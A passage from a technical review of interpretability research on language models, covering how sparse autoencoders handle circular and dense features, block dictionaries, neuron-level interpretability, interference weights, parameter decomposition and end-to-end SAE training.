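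Moving an activation steadily around the circle at layer 2 barely changed the model's output near each day and changed it quickly in between. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty about the day didn't place the activation between two days on the circle either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", it moved towards the centre rather than around the circle towards Tuesday.

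These results are fairly encouraging for ordinary SAEs. An SAE could reconstruct the days using seven latents, one for each day, with only one active at a time. A weaker activation would indicate uncertainty. The activations would lack only the order of the days, which appears in the angles between the latents' directions. But weekdays are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

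### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose that a feature does fill a whole circle of radius 1 evenly, and that an SAE has $N$ evenly spaced latents, of which one may be active. The worst point lies midway between two latents, at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each. The best strength there is $\cos(\pi/N)$, which leaves a squared error of

$$\sin^2(\pi/N)$$

The largest squared error is 19 per cent of the squared radius with 7 latents and 1 per cent with 32. The average errors are about 6 and 0.3 per cent. Adding latents therefore improves the reconstruction score but makes the circle harder to see. Anyone reading the larger dictionary would find 32 latents, each with its own description, and no indication that they belong to one feature.

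A more compact solution, three latents 120 degrees apart, can rebuild every point exactly if two may be active at once. But if the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, the three latents have a loss of $2\lambda$ almost everywhere, while the 32 latents have a loss of $\lambda$ plus an average error of 0.003. The 32 latents therefore have the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.003. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that covering curved features with many latents is the predictable optimum of a sparsity term that penalizes each direction separately.

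Covering a curve also takes latents away from other features. For large $N$ the average error is about $\pi^2/3N^2$, so adding one latent lowers it by about $2\pi^2/3N^3$. If the circle is present on 1 per cent of tokens, the SAE should use about 40 latents for it before using one for a separate feature of the same strength that occurs once in a million tokens.

Features that vary in more ways need many more latents. If a feature can vary in $d$ ways besides its strength, the error falls only as $N^{-2/d}$ when $N$ latents represent it. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common ordinary feature falls as $i^{-\alpha}$, so that omitting all but the $m$ most common leaves an error proportional to $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. If $2/d$ is smaller than $\alpha-1$, most of the latents in a growing dictionary go to this one feature, and the SAE finds new features more and more slowly. With $\alpha=2$,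 this happens when $d$ is 3 or more. With $\alpha=1.1$, which is closer to the pattern of word frequencies, it happens only when $d$ is above 20, so it is unclear how much of a problem this is for language models. The leftover error is not a linear function of the activation, so it might also explain some of the nonlinear error and the apparently constant term in SAE scaling.

### Curved features in Llama

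*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how real SAEs handle such features. A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape, such as a circle or a helix, on which the activations for one concept lie. The paper distinguishes three outcomes. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents rebuilds all of it, as the three latents above do. It shatters the manifold if different latents cover different parts with little overlap. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many latents overlap and no small group can rebuild the whole manifold.

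On synthetic data, a very low L0 led to shattering, an intermediate L0 to capture, and too high an L0 to dilution. The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For concepts such as temperature, colour and years, reconstructing the shape took far more latents than the shape has dimensions, which the researchers classify as dilution. When representing years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

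Bhalla and colleagues note that an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the shape, though not necessarily in a usable form. Digit and decade are a sensible way to describe a year, but it is hard to find out which latents belong together. Grouping latents by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, worked poorly in Llama. Grouping them by whether they fire together or exclude each other worked better. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. But many latents respond to several things at once, so the researchers regard this grouping as an unreliable workaround.

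### Dictionaries of blocks

The alternative is to build the groups into the dictionary. Fel and colleagues, who overlap with the group behind the Llama study and work mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, replace each latent with a block of $b$ directions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S} D_g\, z_g$$

Here $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$, $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coordinates that can be negative, and $S$ contains the $k$ blocks with the largest $\lVert z_g \rVert$. The length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block shows which value the feature has. An ordinary SAE is close to the case $b=1$. One block with $b=2$ can represent a circle with zero error, using only one active unit. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the method to robot models,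 explains that a block has to switch on or off as a whole because it would break up into ordinary latents if its coordinates could switch separately.

Blocks also reduce the number of bits needed to specify what is active. Choosing 16 of 4,096 blocks takes about 148 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 48 directions individually from 12,288 takes about 449 bits. But blocks are less flexible, because an ordinary SAE can combine any directions. Fel and colleagues therefore compared the total description length, including the strengths and the remaining error. For the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when blocks had 16 dimensions available, they used about three on average.

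On synthetic mixtures of lines and curved shapes, a single block reconstructed 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in a feature's contribution, compared with 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, curve-detecting neurons and SAE latents each respond to curves of a particular orientation. One block covered all orientations, which supports the idea that the separate curve detectors each capture part of a single feature.

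In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found that blocks recovered 77 per cent of the variance of the features' contributions on synthetic data. An SAE of the same size recovered 36 per cent, or up to 65 per cent after its latents were grouped. But they also found more problems with blocks. Some curved features were split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. A new selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete, raised the share of well-recovered features from 77 to 90 per cent. Conversely, one three-dimensional block could absorb up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. They tried mixing block sizes, but training failed to match features to blocks of the right size. In real vision models, most of the features they tested were spread over several blocks.

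Using blocks therefore means assuming that every feature has at most $b$ dimensions, instead of exactly one. This fits curved features better, but the block size is another setting that can be wrong. Both studies also took their real activations from vision models, where position, orientation and lighting vary continuously. Language may contain fewer such features. Engels and colleagues expected to find more interpretable ones than they did, and could not tell whether their method had missed them or there were few to find.

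### Features coded by size

Blocks don't help if two features share the same direction. Suppose a network stores two digits, $a$ and $b$, as the single number $10a+b$ along one direction, so a strength of 47 means 4 and 7. One latent rebuilds this perfectly, but its strength mixes both digits. No weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover $b$, because as the stored number counts up, $b$ drops from 9 to 0 each time $a$ goes up by one. The two contributions still add, so the three claims at the start of this section all hold, but the example violates an unstated fourth claim, that different features have different directions.

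Csordás and colleagues (2024) found representations of this kind in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and store everything in one vector. The networks had to memorise a sequence and repeat it, and they marked each item's position by the size of its contribution to that vector. In their study of SAE error, Engels and colleagues call these features "onion-like" because they lie in layers rather than in their own linear subspaces.

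This refutes the claim that neural networks in general represent everything as directions, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The networks that relied entirely on magnitude were the smallest, and larger ones trained on the same task learned linear representations. A transformer also has less need to pack a sequence into one vector, because attention gives it access to earlier tokens. It could still use magnitude this way where space is limited, and an SAE's reconstruction error wouldn't reveal it.

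### Latents that are active much of the time

The sparsity assumption also has exceptions. Many SAEs have dense latents, which fire on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. Researchers have often treated them as a training fault, or added penalties to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) examined these latents, mostly in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and concluded that many reflect something real in the model.

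In their main test, they removed the space spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations of layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. This shows that dense latents respond to something particular in the activations, but not that the model uses it, because random variation that is always present along the same directions could give the same result.

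Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. We should expect this if a feature can vary in both directions along a line, because a latent's strength can't be negative. A single latent could cover the whole line if the decoder's constant term shifted the starting point to one end, but it would be on nearly all the time. A pair can stay off when the feature is close to zero, so it has a lower sparsity penalty. One feature therefore takes two latents, and someone who describes them separately may miss the connection.

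Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latent:

- Position latents track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text.
- Some latents in early layers separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in".
- Alphabet latents in the last layer promote or suppress next tokens that start with a certain letter, and make up 20 per cent of the dense latents there.
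- Another group in that layer lies in directions with little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and some of its latents affect how confident the prediction is.
- Context latents in the middle layers fire on long stretches of text about one topic, but the topic differs from text to text.

The confidence latents have the best evidence that the model uses them. Removing one pair changed how widely the model spread its probability over next tokens. The change was much smaller when the researchers froze the step that rescales the activation before the output, which fits a known mechanism for controlling confidence. They also steered the model with pairs of context latents. An AI judge could usually tell which of the pair's two topics in the original text the output had moved towards, but it found 53 to 80 per cent of outputs unclear when it had to rely on examples from other texts.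 The model may give these directions a new meaning in each text, in which case a fixed description of such a latent would be misleading.

Fewer than half of the dense latents fit any of these kinds, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. One pair of dense latents mostly reconstructs the first principal component. Delisle and Tan showed that when such a direction dominates the variance, it can be decomposed in many equally good ways, so the latents that represent it may be arbitrary even if the signal is real. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that, because dense features often occur together, the dense latents may span the right space even if no single latent aligns with a variable the model uses.

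Dense features also leave fewer latents for other features. If ten dense features are present on every token, a TopK SAE with 32 active latents per token has only 22 left. Penalising dense latents would free the other ten, but the SAE would then omit information that the model may need on every token.

### The strong and weak feature hypotheses

Whether this counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on whether we mean the weak version or the strong one, which says that models represent everything as directions. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, considers the strong version far more speculative than the weak one. Finding many directions, or a long list of interpretable latents, is weak evidence for the strong version, because a method that looks for directions would find them whether or not the model also contains something else.

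In the comments on the essay, Smith says the strong version implies that any mechanism in the model can usefully be broken down into directions with specific functions, so a mechanism that is hard to describe this way would be evidence against it. One could always save the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, but it would then predict less. In a later review, Smith wrote that the essay should have been more confident that the strong version is wrong.

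*SAE Feature Geometry Is Outside the Superposition Hypothesis* (Jake Mendel, 2024) argues that superposition explains why feature directions overlap, but not how they are arranged. Any of the five features in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found could have been at any corner, whereas the days of the week lie in order around their circle. A list of latents with descriptions omits this arrangement, and Mendel argues that providing the matrix of directions as well explains no more than providing the model's weights. Adam Scherlis writes in a review that feature directions group with similar features instead of being "crammed together arbitrarily".

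The order of the days needs an explanation, but the explanation may lie in the training data rather than in how the model computes. Gupta and colleagues cite Prieto and colleagues (2026), who show that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements. GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic, so its circle may have arisen this way. In Mistral, moving the activation around the circle changes the answer, so the arrangement seems to matter for the computation too. Mendel's objection is therefore strongest where someone has done an intervention of this kind.

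Engels and colleagues give the main reply on behalf of linearity. A circle isn't a direction, but it lies in a plane, and the model can add a point in that plane to everything else in the activation. They propose a broader hypothesis,

$$x = \sum_i V_i\, f_i$$

in which $f_i$ is a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, the columns of $V_i$ span the feature's own small subspace, different subspaces are nearly perpendicular, and few features are active at once. This gives up only the claim that features are one-dimensional. It covers circles, helices and the other curved shapes, and it is the assumption behind block dictionaries. Dense features fit less well, though one could set aside a fixed subspace for them.

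The broader hypothesis is testable only if it limits the number of dimensions a subspace can have, because a single feature that filled the whole activation space would fit every model. If subspaces are small, the hypothesis predicts that changing the rest of the text should shift all values of a feature by the same amount and leave their arrangement alone. Gupta and colleagues' data can be used to test this. They took thousands of web excerpts that end in a weekday and swapped in the other six days. Within the plane of the circle, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius across different texts. Subtracting each text's average over the seven days reduced this to 0.23, so a shift common to all seven days accounted for about 87 per cent of the squared scatter, as the hypothesis predicts. The texts also changed the size of the circle somewhat, which simple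 addition doesn't explain.

The broader version can accommodate another circle, but a feature whose subspace turned as the context changed would count against it, if later layers still read it as the same feature. So would features in a language model that share a subspace and differ only in size, as in the small recurrent networks. A third kind of evidence would be a computation that needs so many features at once that their subspaces can't stay nearly perpendicular. In each case, an intervention would have to show that the model uses the feature, because almost any set of activations can be described in a nonlinear way.

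## Whether neurons or weights are better units than learned directions

An SAE is trained without regard to what later layers do with the activations, so its dictionary may include distinctions that the model never uses. Some researchers therefore prefer to study the model's own neurons or weights. Interest in neurons grew quickly in late 2026, when several groups reported that neurons in current language models are much easier to understand than early SAE work had suggested.

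### Structure in the data and structure in the computation

In *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations capture the statistical structure of a layer, for example by giving the shortest description of it. Features of the model are real features in the causal sense. One way to look for them is to search for the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph of the whole model, with the fewest connections between features.

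The structure of a model's activations can differ from the structure of its computation, even in a very simple model. Suppose a model adds two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, but $y$ happens to equal $\sin x$ throughout its data. The activations then lie on a curve, and an SAE could use hundreds of latents to cover it, although the model's computation doesn't depend on the curve's shape. Text has many such regularities, and no model of finite size can learn to use them all. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that explaining the activations fully may be harder than explaining the model. The random transformers that Heap and colleagues studied are the extreme case.

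If the model does use the curve, the SAE may still divide it differently than the later layers do. The SAE might have 500 latents for short segments of similar length, while the later layers read 100 directions, spaced coarsely along most of the curve and very finely in a few places. The activations don't show which parts of the curve matter.

Another example is an MLP with ten neurons that takes a number $x$ and approximates $x^2$. Its output is $w \cdot a$, where $a$ is the list of ten activations and $w$ a fixed list of weights, so only the activations' component along $w$ affects anything later. Nothing in the activations singles out this direction, and an SAE or a principal component analysis would probably return others. The weights reveal it at once. So do gradients, as a commenter on the essay pointed out. If the training loss is $(w \cdot a - x^2)^2$, its gradient with respect to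 the activations is

$$2\,(w \cdot a - x^2)\,w$$

which is a multiple of $w$ for every input.

Weights are harder to read in a large model. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons, so each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. Each function produces activity in ten dimensions, but the model may need only one of them. Latents in the other nine dimensions could still look interpretable because they would fire on roughly the right texts.

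Many readers liked the essay's examples but not its title. One commented that an SAE with a latent for "red square" still shows that the model represents red and square, and that we can work out afterwards how the model combines them. The authors replied that the same defence applies to the raw list of activations, which is complete and has no reconstruction error, and that working out how the model combines concepts is the whole task. The commenter objected that nobody can recognise a concept in the raw list, and that recognisable concepts are most of what an SAE adds. They were partly using "real feature" in different senses, since the essay is about causal use and the comments are about recognisability.

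Other readers suggested checking each latent by intervention. If a latent describes something the model ignores, such as the sine curve, removing it should have no effect. This test is good at filtering out such latents, but it is worse at distinguishing a real feature from a direction that only approximates one, because removing a direction that overlaps with a real feature also changes the output. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that they had no conclusive argument. Their examples show that SAE latents can miss the features a model uses, but not how often this happens in practice.

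### The case for neurons

A neuron has a better claim to be a unit of computation than an arbitrary direction, because the model computes each neuron's activation separately. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The output of an MLP is therefore

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, w_i$$

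where $a_i(h)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ its fixed vector. This looks just like an SAE's decoder, except that it is exact and needs no extra training. In many current models the activation can be negative as well as positive, so a neuron has two "poles", one that adds its vector and one that subtracts it.

When SAEs became popular, the common view was that each neuron mixes unrelated things, which would make the formula of little use. Much of the early evidence came from the image classifier InceptionV1, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, was one of those researchers. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape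 that cats and cars share.

In a second well-known example, a circuit seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron recovers the feature from this combination, and knows of no other published circuit that spreads a feature over several neurons and later recovers it.

The last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neuron made sense, seems to have had architectural problems. Cammarata judges 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Shrinking the network made its neurons more general, with one neuron for many kinds of car, but didn't make it combine unrelated things.

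Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity arises because neurons come to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

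The reinterpreted examples remove some of the historical support for superposition, but they don't affect the evidence from Elhage and colleagues' small network, which stored five features in two dimensions. An image classifier is weak evidence about language models either way, so the argument has to depend mostly on results from language models.

The most detailed results on neurons come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the essay. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many small MLPs ("experts") in a layer. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on every forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that MLP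 neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and had used the neurons to trace circuits.

For a model with a loss of 2.5 nats, a rise of 2.9 per cent would be about 0.07 nats. That is less than the increase from splicing one small SAE into any of the nine models that Delisle and Tan measured, even though the silencing applies to every layer. The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because an SAE replaces the whole residual stream, while silencing neurons leaves the attention modules and everything already in the stream alone.

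Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write short descriptions of them, which they tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulated activations, based on the description, repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This test covered strong activations only.
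- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The writing test is the most impressive of these, since a vague description would be unlikely to lead to a new record. The 95 per cent is easier to achieve, because telling a passage about Colorado from a random one takes much less precision than telling it from a passage about Utah.

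### What neurons write

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. They interpreted the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, a method that picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues presented the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

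One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about the author of the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" in both cases. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its contribution is the same for both prompts. Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

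They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Third, they found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

A neuron always writes the same vector, up to sign and size, so it had to write the same thing in both John prompts. The substantive finding is that this vector usually has a single readable meaning. The J-lens picks out concepts that the model could verbalise, so it may miss anything else the vector carries.

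### One job, and the weak activations

Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent depends on the threshold for weak activations, the depth of the layer and how broadly one defines a concept, as a note in the essay explains. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting these as separate jobs gives a lower figure than counting them as offshoots. The tools can also make a neuron seem to have more jobs than it does. Some apparently unrelated jobs of the Titanic neuron turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

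This would settle little if the weak activations mattered. Silencing them raises the average loss by only 2.9 per cent, but that is equivalent to losing over 40 per cent of the training compute if loss falls with compute as slowly as in the earlier GPT-4 illustration. An average can also hide a large effect on a few unusual tokens. A method meant to explain surprising behaviour should work on surprising inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results rest on and proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

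The pseudonymous researchers behind inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the silencing test on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. The number of neurons nevertheless rose in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

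| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The model that Tigges and colleagues chose is also less sparse than it looks. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8 per cent) in each layer's selected experts, but left every neuron active in another expert that is always on. With those neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12 per cent.

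Part of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model from the Goodfire paper, where the choice of expert depends less on which token it is.

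This evidence shows that a complete account of one prediction by a large model would involve a great many neurons, not that individual neurons are hard to describe. Understanding a neuron is a much smaller achievement than understanding a computation. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people currently understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

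### Interference between legible units

Interpretable neurons would not rule out superposition in the residual stream either. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, for instance if the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. If a layer of 1,024 neurons writes into a residual stream with 256 dimensions, the neurons' output vectors have to overlap and interfere, even if each neuron represents exactly one feature.

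In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied the consequences in a one-layer transformer of this size. They worked with virtual weights, which measure how strongly one unit directly affects another through the residual stream. If unit $i$ writes the vector $w_i$ and unit $j$ reads along $r_j$, the virtual weight from $i$ to $j$ is $r_j \cdot w_i$. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions and exists only because the vectors have to share a small space.

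The pentagon of Elhage and colleagues shows how such weights arise. If the columns of $W$ are its five feature directions, the effective weights between features are the entries of $W^\top W$, the quantity studied in an earlier toy model on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. The four weights to other features have no function and follow from the angles between the directions.

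The clearest case in the one-layer model involves only whole tokens, so a bad dictionary can't explain it. The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, which gives about 16.8 million direct connections from a current token to a possible next one, but only about 2.1 million trained numbers determine them all. When the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN", the largest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only do harm, though other paths usually outweigh it.

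Turner and colleagues score each weight on its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it, and its effectiveness, which is the average KL divergence it causes. They estimate the KL divergence from the weight's contribution to the scores of all possible next tokens, using the same kind of formula that approximates the damage from a small SAE error. To apply this to the MLP, they replace it with a transcoder, a network that resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input.

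The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its importance. One transcoder feature fires on line breaks in code, yet its largest positive weights come from token positions, and the weight from the line-break token is small. A second path from position, through attention, almost cancels the position weights. The feature gets its signal from earlier code tokens through attention, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from firing on those tokens. Sorting by effectiveness brought these weights to the top.

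Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. This is encouraging, but many weights remain. Writing out every connection turns the one-layer model's 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights, so the last 15 per cent still comes to about 50 million. Nearly half of all the virtual weights were helpful on average. An estimated 2.4 per cent of them supply 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, but even these outnumber the original model's parameters.

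Turner and colleagues blame the choice of units more than interference, and think the same model could look much sparser in another basis, such as one that groups tokens by language or part of speech. Anyone who connects neurons into circuits faces the same problem, because clear descriptions of two neurons don't show whether the weight between them has any effect.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition seeks to explain a model's weights by splitting them into parts, only a few of which the model needs for any given input. According to Turner and colleagues, the original version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that few of them be active on any one input, and that each be simple, meaning that it involves as few weight matrices and dimensions as possible.

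A more scalable successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, writes each matrix as a sum of the simplest possible parts:

$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top$$

Part $c$ reads the activation's component along $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. For each input, the method estimates an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the part by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same under this random damage, and a penalty pushes the importances towards zero. The method therefore tests directly whether the model needs a part, which an SAE's loss never does.

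This handles several of the cases that are difficult for SAEs. In the $x^2$ network, the useful direction $w$ is already in the weights. If a layer reads only the sum of "red" and "circle", a single part can read along both directions. No part has to describe the sine curve, because no weight depends on it. But the descriptions of the parts still have to come from data. One reply to Chughtai and Bushnaq points out that a classifier's weights can separate A from B without showing what A and B are.

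Most of the evidence comes from toy models with known mechanisms. The original version recovered the features of a small network with superposition, and mechanisms that spanned multiple layers. It also separated the functions in a network from Braun and colleagues (2025) that appeared to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. That last test is now in doubt because *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that the network's advantage comes from an unintended mixing of its inputs and vanishes without it. If the network doesn't compute 100 functions, finding 100 parts doesn't show that the method recovers known mechanisms.

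The largest models that Turner and colleagues mention in their review of this work are small transformers, including GPT-2. Neuron studies cover models hundreds of times larger. Other researchers avoid the decomposition problem by training models whose weights are mostly zero from the start.

Parameter decomposition also keeps a sparsity assumption, which it applies to mechanisms instead of features. If a model always uses two parts together, the objective has the same trouble as an SAE with two features that always co-occur. Put $u_1$ and $u_2$ in the columns of a matrix $U$, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the columns of $V$. For any invertible two-by-two matrix $A$,

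$$U V^\top = (U A)\,(A^{-1} V^\top)$$

The right-hand side splits the same sum into two different parts. If the model needs both of these parts whenever it needs the original pair, the importance penalty is the same for either description, so the objective cannot determine which pair of mechanisms the model has.

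## Objectives that change the target

Parameter decomposition does not reconstruct activations. Other researchers have kept more of the SAE's design but changed what it is trained to match, or kept the SAE and changed the language model instead. The most recent alternative still reconstructs activations, but from a few paragraphs of English rather than a list of latents.

### Matching the model's output

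Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on the splicing test itself. In place of the squared error, their loss has the KL divergence between the spliced model's next-token probabilities $\hat y$ and the original ones $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y,\, y) + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

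Training an SAE end to end in this way doesn't reward it for reconstructing anything that doesn't affect later layers. In the quotation-marks example, its single latent would represent the weak direction rather than the strong one, because later layers use only the weak one.

The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 that increase the model's loss by similar amounts when their reconstructions replace the layer's activations. The third is also trained to keep activations in later layers close to their original values.

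| Training objective | L0 | Latents in use | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At a given L0, splicing either end-to-end SAE into the model raised its loss by less than 45 per cent of the increase caused by the ordinary SAE. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much training data made no noticeable difference. All three used an L1 penalty, so the comparison is with a design that newer SAEs have outperformed.

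The end-to-end SAE may need fewer latents because the ordinary SAE uses many of its latents on structure that hardly affects the predictions, as Braun and colleagues believe. Alternatively, the end-to-end SAE may lead to the same predictions through computations that the original model doesn't use.

A small example shows how the second could happen. Suppose an activation has three entries. The first is 1 or 0 depending on some concept, and the second is always 0 in normal operation. The next layer adds

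$$\max(0,\,a_1) + \max(0,\,2a_2)$$

to the third entry, which alone determines the prediction. The activation (1, 0, 0) then becomes (1, 0, 1). If the SAE outputs (0, ½, 0) instead, the result is (0, ½, 1). The prediction is the same, so the KL divergence is zero, and the L1 penalty is half as large because the second entry has twice the effect. The loss therefore favours a latent along a direction that the model never uses.

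The GPT-2 results suggest that something like this does happen. With the output-only SAE in place, activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. Two output-only SAEs with different random starts also learned quite different directions. Braun and colleagues therefore added a third term to the loss,

$$\frac{\beta}{L-\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

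where $\ell$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the SAE. In the example, the shortcut now adds a squared error of 1.25 at the next layer. On GPT-2, this term brought the errors in later layers close to those of an ordinary SAE and made the directions similar across runs, while L0 stayed at about half the ordinary level. The latents were at least as easy to interpret.

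The extra term brings back part of the original problem, though. The residual stream carries its contents forward, so a strong direction that no layer reads is still present several layers later, and reconstructing it again lowers the SAE's loss. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may encourage less important features. The strength of this effect depends on $\beta$, which researchers have to choose.

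End-to-end training also neglects rare features. Omitting a feature raises the reconstruction loss by the feature's frequency times its mean squared strength. With end-to-end training, the loss rises by the feature's frequency times its effect on the predictions, so omitting a feature that changes the model's behaviour once in a million tokens still barely changes the loss.

### A short fine-tune

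End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long as ordinary training in these experiments, and few researchers adopted it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short final stage is usually enough. The SAE first trains on squared error, then trains on both squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens, rescaled at every step so that the two count equally.

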